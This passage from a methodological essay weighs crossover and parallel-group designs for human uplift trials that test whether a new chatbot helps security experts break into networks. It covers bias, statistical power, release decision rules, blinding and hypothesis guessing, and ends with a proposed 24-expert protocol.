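For a safety decision, underestimating uplift may do much more harm than overestimating it. A false alarm might delay a useful model or lead a company to add safeguards that block legitimate research, but missing real uplift might give a dangerous tool to people who want to use it. In discussing its own trial, OpenAI says that standard statistical methods are designed mainly to avoid false positives, although false negatives may be much more harmful in tests of model risk.

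How much worse depends on whether the company can reverse its decision. The METR post argues that a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after a later trial finds a problem. A company can't do that once it has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

How this affects the choice of design depends on how the company turns a result into a decision. Suppose an uplift of 0.5 SD would be dangerous, and our team tests its 24 experts. Under a lenient rule, the company releases the model unless the measured uplift is statistically significant. Under a strict rule, it releases the model only if the whole 95% interval for the uplift is below 0.5 SD. The table shows the chance of release at ρ = 0.5, assuming that the parallel-group trial is unbiased and each expert in it does one task.

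| Design | Dangerous model, lenient rule | Dangerous model, strict rule | Model with no uplift, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel-group | 77% | 2.5% | 23% |
| Crossover, unbiased | 31% | 2.5% | 69% |
| Crossover, estimate 0.2 SD too low | 69% | 16% | 93% |
| Crossover, estimate 0.2 SD too high | 7% | 0.2% | 31% |

Under the lenient rule, separate groups are a poor choice because the parallel-group trial is too imprecise to detect the uplift and would lead to the dangerous model being released about three times in four. Even a crossover that underestimates uplift by 0.2 SD does slightly better. The crossover loses this advantage only if it underestimates the true uplift by at least half.

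The strict rule makes imprecision much less dangerous, because a small parallel-group trial rarely clears any model. The main drawback of such a trial is that the company often holds back a harmless model. The greatest danger is now a crossover that underestimates uplift, because its interval is narrow and too low. This danger increases with the size of the trial. With 150 people, a crossover whose estimate is 0.2 SD too low would clear the dangerous model 69% of the time, while an unbiased parallel-group trial would still do so only 2.5% of the time. The parallel-group trial would also clear a harmless model 86% of the time, so separate groups are clearly better at that size.

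The direction of the bias therefore matters more than its contribution to mean squared error. If a team expects frustration or dependence on the chatbot to make its estimate too high, a crossover is a cautious choice under either rule, though it will produce more false alarms. Under the lenient rule, the last crossover in the table would produce a significant uplift 16% of the time when there was none. If the team expects experts to learn from the chatbot and use that knowledge unaided, the estimate will be too low, and a narrow interval from a crossover could give false confidence.

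A team that has to use separate groups can miss fewer uplifts by raising the alarm on weaker evidence. The parallel-group trial would need a false-alarm rate of about 23% to miss a 0.5 SD uplift only 31% of the time, as the unbiased crossover does. The guidelines' threshold of 0.005 for new claims is stricter, and with 24 experts it would raise the share of missed uplifts to 64% in the crossover and 94% in the parallel-group trial. That threshold may suit a journal article announcing an effect, but a company shouldn't treat failure to reach it as evidence that a model is safe.

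Of the three large trials, only the one by Hong and colleagues would pass a version of the strict rule, and only if the threshold for dangerous uplift were above 6.9 percentage points (at 15, for example). A regulator worried about a doubling of the success rate would still have to treat this trial's result as inconclusive.

### When separate groups are worth the cost

Hong and colleagues had little choice but to use separate groups. After eight weeks of learning to work in a laboratory, participants were no longer novices, so in a crossover trial carryover would have hidden almost any effect of AI. A second period would also have extended the trial from eight weeks to 16. AI companies released four new frontier models during the first eight weeks, so people who had AI second would have used different models from those who had it first.

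Novices are also easier to recruit than experts, but the trial still cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. According to the METR post, most of the cost is fixed, so each additional participant should cost much less than that average. The post describes a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money.

RAND also had good reason to use separate groups. If AI mainly helps novices get started, they would probably still know how to start after losing access to it, so a crossover would understate the uplift.

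The case for separate groups is weakest for OpenAI's experts. They already had years of training, and the five tasks covered unrelated subjects and took only 20 to 30 minutes each. With 50 experts and ρ = 0.5, a crossover would have been more accurate than one-task parallel groups if its bias was below 0.24 SD. OpenAI also wanted as few people as possible to see sensitive material, which is another reason to get more information from each participant, although a second set of tasks would show each expert more of that material.

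A trial with separate groups can also compare two AI systems, so nobody has to work without AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave each participant one of two Claude models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

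Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't withhold the work that AI would help with most, as many developers had done in METR's earlier trial. People who refuse to give up AI could also take part. But the comparison shows only how much more the newer model helps than the older one. The pilot's result would be the same whether Opus 4.6 had made people three times as fast as they were without AI or had not helped at all. In the first case, Fable 5 would make them more than five times as fast as they were without AI.

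## How can a trial keep the power and weaken the cues?

A team can keep a crossover's precision and still get one comparison that the second condition can't have influenced by also analyzing the first session as a small parallel-group trial. For this to work, experts must not learn about the second condition until the first session is over. Performance-based pay, balanced tasks and blind grading can reduce some of the remaining bias. Experts will still know when they are using a chatbot, and there is little direct evidence on how well these remedies work in uplift trials.

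### A baseline task, then separate groups

In the simplest alternative to a crossover, all 24 experts attack one network unaided, then all attack a second, with a random half given the chatbot. Nobody works without the chatbot after using it, so what they learn from it can't raise an unaided score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends collecting baseline data before randomisation, or at least before participants learn their assignment. If the team doesn't mention the chatbot until the baseline task is over, participants' hopes and fears about AI can't affect the baseline scores.

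This design removes carryover from the chatbot but leaves some of the cues. Experts who receive the chatbot work both with and without it, and they have an unaided score to beat. The others may still become discouraged if they find out that their colleagues have the chatbot.

The main drawback is lower precision. At ρ = 0.5, the team needs 95 experts to detect an uplift of 0.5 SD, while a crossover with the same number of sessions per expert needs 32. Adding baseline tasks helps a little. The average score on k baseline tasks predicts a share kρ²/(1+(k−1)ρ) of the variation in the final score, so two tasks reduce the number of experts needed from 95 to 84, and four reduce it to 76. No number of baseline tasks can reduce it below 63, because they measure an expert's lasting skill and can't predict chance variation in the final score.

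The team should adjust for the baseline score in its statistical model rather than subtract it. At ρ = 0.5, subtraction gives the same precision as ignoring the baseline, and at ρ = 0.25 it makes the variance 50% larger. Dwan and colleagues discourage a similar practice in crossovers, where researchers analyse the change in people's scores from before to after each session. This can make the estimate less precise and even biased, although some researchers believe it eliminates carryover.

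### A crossover that begins as a parallel-group trial

In the first session of a crossover, half the experts have the chatbot, half don't, and nobody has changed condition yet. Comparing these two groups estimates uplift without carryover. If experts don't know what will happen in the second session, they can't plan to do better in one condition than in the other. In the earlier example of experts who wanted the chatbot to look good, withholding this information halved the bias in the crossover estimate and removed it from the first-session estimate.

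The estimate from the first session alone is much less precise, though. With 24 experts, its 95% interval extends about 0.85 SD either side, compared with 0.42 SD for the whole crossover at ρ = 0.5. The team should therefore commit in advance to reporting both estimates, with the crossover as the main result. This avoids the flaw in the old two-stage procedure, in which researchers used a test for carryover to choose between the estimates.

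Comparing the first-session estimate with the crossover estimate is a weak check on the crossover. The difference between them is half the gap in total scores that the carryover test uses, so it is just as hard to interpret. Its standard error is 0.35 SD with 24 experts, so the estimates could easily differ by half a standard deviation by chance. Adding a baseline task before the first session reduces this standard error to 0.29 SD and narrows the first session's interval, but it does not make the crossover estimate more precise.

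Keeping the second condition secret is difficult in a small profession. If experts take part one after another, those who have finished may tell those who haven't started about it. Testing everyone on the same two days solves this but requires 24 supervised workstations.

An expert who learns on the second morning that the chatbot is gone may also decide to leave. Dwan and colleagues ask researchers to report dropouts separately for each order and session, because people who drop out may be dissatisfied with the condition they were in. As a first step, they prefer an analysis that uses all available scores, so that an expert who leaves early still contributes a first score. This analysis is valid only if the missing scores don't differ systematically from what we would predict from the recorded ones.

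### How much can the team leave unsaid?

The team needs the experts' informed consent, so it can't hide that the trial involves AI. The guidelines require researchers to tell participants about AI involvement, data processing and the logging of their interactions. If researchers use deception, they need an ethics board's approval and must debrief participants afterwards.

The team can still disclose part of the design. It can truthfully say that experts will attack networks on two days with different sets of tools, that some sets include AI, and that the team will explain each day's tools that morning. Tabach did the same in the writing experiment, describing the study truthfully but more broadly than the hypothesis.

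The team should not withhold anything that might change an expert's decision to take part. Some experts would object to helping a company clear a model for release, and others to having their failures recorded. The team should therefore say who is paying for the trial, how it will use the results and what it will record, even though this gives experts a reason to prefer one result. It can leave out which comparison matters most and what it expects to find.

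At the debriefing, the team explains what it withheld and why, and lets experts withdraw their data. The team should wait until the last expert has finished, or the debriefing will spread the hypothesis to those still taking part. Withdrawals can bias the result if experts who did badly without the chatbot are the most likely to withdraw, so the team should report how many withdrew from each order. Partial disclosure also works less well each time, because experts the team has already debriefed will be more suspicious of its next trial, and there may be few others to recruit.

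### More than one tool to compare

A third set of tools could make the comparison between AI and no AI less obvious. If the team tests the new chatbot, an older chatbot and no chatbot, experts who switch between the two chatbots might think the trial is about which version is better. Testing two systems also addresses mono-operation bias, the guidelines' term for drawing conclusions about AI assistance in general from a single model.

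If all 24 experts work with all three sets of tools, the trial can still detect an uplift as small as 0.57 SD from the new chatbot, but it needs 72 sessions instead of 48. If each expert works with only two of the three sets, the trial still needs 48 sessions, but the smallest uplift it can detect rises to 0.81 SD.

A simpler decoy is to change something unimportant, such as the program that experts use to scan the network, and balance the change across conditions. This may not fool many participants, because a chatbot is much more conspicuous than a new scanner. There seems to be no published test of either kind of decoy in an uplift trial.

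Decoys also conflict with the guidelines' recommendation to use identical interfaces in both conditions, with the AI features switched off for the control group. Identical interfaces ensure that only AI can explain a difference in scores, but they also make AI the only difference that participants can see.

### Equal pay for performance

Paying experts for results gives them a reason to try hard in both conditions. In the key-pressing experiment described earlier, researchers asked people to work harder or less hard, and a bonus of around 20 cents removed most of the effect of those requests. A security expert would need a much larger bonus, and nobody knows how large.

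Paying the same bonus for success in both sessions gives experts less incentive to keep going in the unaided one. In the earlier example, getting into a network takes an average of eight hours unaided and four with the chatbot. An expert who hasn't got in yet has a 12% chance of doing so in the next hour without the chatbot and a 22% chance with it. With a $500 bonus for getting in, another hour of work is worth about $59 without the chatbot and $111 with it. If this difference led experts to give up early in the unaided session, it would inflate the estimated uplift.

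Smaller payments for intermediate steps, such as finding a vulnerable machine, would help because experts would have a realistic chance of earning something for more of the day. The team could also compare each expert only with others who had the same tools that day, and pay a bonus to the top half. This makes the average chance of a bonus the same in both conditions, but it reminds everyone that other experts have different tools.

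Bonuses also make cheating more attractive. Paskov and colleagues warn that strong incentives may tempt participants assigned to work without AI to use it anyway. The researchers they interviewed suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study in which participants could admit without penalty that they had used AI. In our trial, experts who admit this would have to keep their bonus.

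The guidelines also call for logging active and idle time, so the team can check whether experts gave up sooner without the chatbot. The team should be careful about adjusting the uplift for time worked, because if the chatbot helps people persist, the adjustment would remove part of its effect.

### Matched networks and blind graders

Two networks and two orders make four sequences. If six experts follow each sequence, both networks appear equally often with and without the chatbot, and equally often on each day. If one network is ten points easier, the difference cancels out of the average uplift. The team should still pilot the networks, because a network that everyone or nobody can break into provides very little information.

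How the team assigns the sequences also matters. Tabach put odd-numbered writers in one group and even-numbered writers in the other to keep the groups about equal in size, arguing that true randomisation adds little in a small sample. Nine writers finished the study in one group and 12 in the other. Anyone who knows such a rule can predict the next person's condition and might, even unconsciously, steer a strong candidate towards one group. For trials with fewer than 500 people, the guidelines recommend concealing the assignments and randomising within blocks of similar participants, which keeps the groups equal without making the next assignment obvious.

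Blind grading is the least controversial remedy. The guidelines suggest a reliability between graders above 0.70, which means that roughly 70% or more of the variation in scores reflects differences in the work and the rest is grading noise. A crossover is particularly sensitive to this noise because subtracting one of a participant's scores from the other removes differences in skill between participants but keeps the noise in both scores.

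| Grading | Experts needed, parallel-group | Experts needed, crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly consistent | 126 | 32 |
| One grader, reliability 0.70 | 180 | 59 |
| Average of two such graders | 153 | 45 |

These figures are for an uplift of 0.5 SD and assume that ρ would be 0.5 with perfect grading. Hiring a second grader is probably much easier than finding 14 more experts. The same two graders should mark both of an expert's reports, so that a strict grader lowers both scores equally. Marking the reports in random order, and some time apart, makes it harder for graders to recognise that two reports came from the same person. The team can also check how well the blinding worked by asking graders to guess each report's condition.

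### Finding out what participants guessed

Researchers can measure hypothesis guessing by asking participants afterwards what they think the study was about. Tabach put this question at the very end and placed open questions before those with fixed answers, because a list of options can suggest an answer that participants hadn't thought of.

Psychologists call such questions suspicion probes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?* reports that researchers have used them for decades without experimentally testing whether they work. Orne's "pact of ignorance" is a good reason to doubt them, since participants may not want to admit they saw through the study.

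*The Perceived Awareness of the Research Hypothesis Scale* (Rubin, 2016) presents a four-item questionnaire. According to Rubin's separate page about the scale, participants rate statements such as "I knew what the researchers were investigating in this research" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A survey of published studies found that the four answers agreed well with one another and that participants generally didn't feel very aware of the hypothesis.

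Consistent answers show that the items measure the same thing, but not that participants are right about the hypothesis. An expert who is confident but wrong still gets a high score. In a crossover uplift trial, most experts will probably score high because the comparison is easy to see. Three further questions would be more useful: which result participants thought the team wanted, which result they wanted themselves, and whether they worked differently because of it.

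With 24 experts, none of these answers can show that guessing had no effect, because the correlation between experts' awareness scores and their individual uplift would have to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. Even a significant correlation would be ambiguous, since experts may have guessed the purpose of the trial from how much the chatbot helped them.

Giving small groups opposite hints avoids this ambiguity because the team decides at random who hears which hint. In *The good-subject effect*, someone working with the researchers told 100 participants a supposed hypothesis before they began. Participants tended to confirm it, though this depended on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter. The bounding experiments by de Quidt and colleagues extended this to hints in both directions.

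Our team doesn't have enough experts for this. If it told 12 of them that it expected the chatbot to help and the other 12 that it didn't, it could reliably detect only a gap of 1.14 SD between the two groups' uplifts (at ρ = 0.5). Detecting a gap of 0.6 SD, the average response to the strong messages in those online experiments, would take 88 people, and detecting 0.13 SD, the average for the weak ones, would take nearly 1,900. The hints would also influence the result the trial is supposed to measure. Testing them beforehand on students or junior staff with a shorter task would be better, though they may respond differently from experts.

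### Why dropping the people who guessed can make things worse

Removing participants who guessed the hypothesis is a problem because they guess after they have started using the AI, and whether they guess may depend on what the AI did for them. Tabach planned to remove such participants, but nobody guessed.

Suppose the chatbot raises half the experts' scores by 20 points and does nothing for the other half, so the average uplift is 10 points. Experts who see their work improve are more likely to realise what the trial is about, so 75% of them guess correctly, compared with 25% of the others. Guessing doesn't change anyone's behaviour. If the team drops everyone who guessed correctly, three-quarters of those who remain gained nothing, and the estimated uplift falls to 5 points.

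In a parallel-group trial, dropping guessers can also undo the randomisation. Suppose half the experts are strong and average 60 points unaided, the other half are weak and average 40, and the chatbot adds 10 points for everyone. In the chatbot group, 60% of the strong experts and 20% of the weak ones guess the hypothesis. Nobody in the control group does. After the team drops the guessers, the chatbot group averages 56.7 points and the control group 50, so the estimated uplift is 6.7 points instead of 10. The estimate is too low because the chatbot group lost more strong experts than weak ones.

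The guidelines require researchers to register any later exclusions in advance, report how many people they excluded and why, and show the results with and without them. This prevents a team from choosing exclusions to suit its conclusion, but a rule that drops the wrong people biases the results even if the team registered it in advance. The main analysis should keep everyone. If the team wants to know whether beliefs matter, it can compare experts by the attitudes to AI they held before the trial, which the chatbot can't have affected.

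### What the reporting standards require

Dwan and colleagues changed 14 items of medicine's standard checklist to suit crossovers. Researchers should explain why they chose a crossover, describe the sessions and any gap between them, and base the sample size on how much the difference between a person's two scores varies from person to person. They should analyse each person's scores as a pair and report the results for each condition in each session. Ideally, they should also publish the correlation between the scores to help later teams plan their trials. For a yes-or-no outcome, a table should show how many people succeeded in both conditions, in only one, or in neither.

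Medical researchers already follow some of this advice. Dwan and colleagues cite a review of 127 crossover trials published in December 2000, of which 121 reported a paired analysis. But in a later review of 75 pain trials, only 23 clearly based the sample size on variation within participants. If uplift researchers had followed the checklist, the reverse-engineering crossover described earlier would have had a paired analysis and a better chance of detecting a benefit for experts.

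The checklist is mainly for trials in which individuals switch between two conditions. The EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research, also lists a 2025 version for cluster crossovers, in which whole groups switch together. That design would suit security teams whose members share everything they learn.

The 2026 guidelines for AI trials give more attention to what participants think but less help with crossovers. Their example of hypothesis guessing is participants who try harder because they have AI and believe the researchers expect them to do better. They recommend that researchers address novelty and differences in motivation, but they give no procedure for preventing or measuring hypothesis guessing.

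None of the 33 guidelines covers crossovers or carryover. The closest are a request to check whether learning and task order affected the results and a warning about "testing effects", in which people improve because they have taken a similar test before. The guidelines' example is a coding test that participants take before and after getting access to AI. In a randomised trial with separate groups, both groups should improve about equally from practice, but without a control group this improvement would be a serious problem.

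The guidelines also call for a questionnaire on AI use and attitudes before randomisation. The answers are useful for the analysis, but a page of questions about AI just before a trial is an obvious cue to the hypothesis. The team could ask these questions weeks earlier, among others about other security tools. Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves research.

### A protocol for the 24 experts

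Our team has decided in advance that an uplift of 0.5 SD or more would be dangerous, and it wants to know whether the new chatbot gives security experts that much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a similar requirement to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, though it is mainly about tests of AI models without human participants.

The experts start the trial with half a day on a small practice network, without AI. The team ranks them by score, divides them into six blocks of four, and randomly assigns the four sequences within each block.

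| Experts | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Network A with the chatbot | Network B without it |
| 6 | Network B with the chatbot | Network A without it |
| 6 | Network A without the chatbot | Network B with it |
| 6 | Network B without the chatbot | Network A with it |

All the experts work on the same days, with the two conditions in separate rooms. The consent form names the sponsor, describes the recordings and how the results will be used, and says the tools will differ between days and may include AI. It also says the team will withhold some details until the end. Each morning, the experts learn which tools they have that day. They receive an hourly rate for up to eight hours a day and the same bonus for each step of the attack in both conditions.

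The computers record which steps each expert completes, and two graders who don't know the condition mark the written reports. After the second day, experts answer the open question, Rubin's four items, and the questions about which result they wanted and which they think the team wanted. The team debriefs them once everyone has finished. At the $150 an hour that METR paid its developers in 2025, paying every expert for 20 hours would cost $72,000 in total, before bonuses.

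The main analysis estimates the average difference between each expert's two scores, adjusted for the day and the network. Whatever it shows, the team also reports a separate analysis of the first day alone, adjusted for the baseline score. If ρ is 0.5, the 95% interval is about ±0.42 SD for the crossover estimate and ±0.74 SD for the first-day estimate. The table shows how to interpret some possible results, in SD.

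| Crossover | First day alone | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (−0.5 to 0.3) | 0.0 (−0.7 to 0.7) | A dangerous uplift is unlikely, unless bias has lowered the estimate by about 0.2 SD or more |
| 0.3 (−0.1 to 0.7) | 0.3 (−0.4 to 1.0) | Inconclusive: the chatbot may be useless or dangerous |
| 0.7 (0.3 to 1.1) | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) | The chatbot helps, and the uplift may be dangerous |
| 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) | 0.9 (0.2 to 1.6) | The uplift is dangerous, unless bias has raised the estimate by at least 0.1 SD |
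| 0.0 (−0.4 to 0.4) | 0.8 (0.1 to 1.5) | Experts may have reused what the chatbot taught them, so the crossover can't clear the model |
| 0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) | 0.0 (−0.7 to 0.7) | Much of the apparent uplift may come from frustration or a change in effort on the second day |

The estimates in the last two rows differ by 0.8 SD. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 0.6 SD about one time in 20, so the team should take such a gap seriously. It should run a new trial with separate groups and treat the model as potentially dangerous until that trial is complete. It should not discard the second day's data and report the first day's result as its main result.

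A smaller gap wouldn't show that the crossover was unbiased. If experts learned a method from the chatbot that raised their scores in the next session by 0.4 SD, the crossover estimate would be 0.2 SD too low, and the team would have little chance of noticing.

The protocol also depends on ρ. If ρ is 0.25, as in the software experiments, the crossover interval extends 0.52 SD on either side of the estimate. Even an estimated uplift of zero would then not rule out a dangerous uplift, and the team would need to recruit more experts before it could clear the model.
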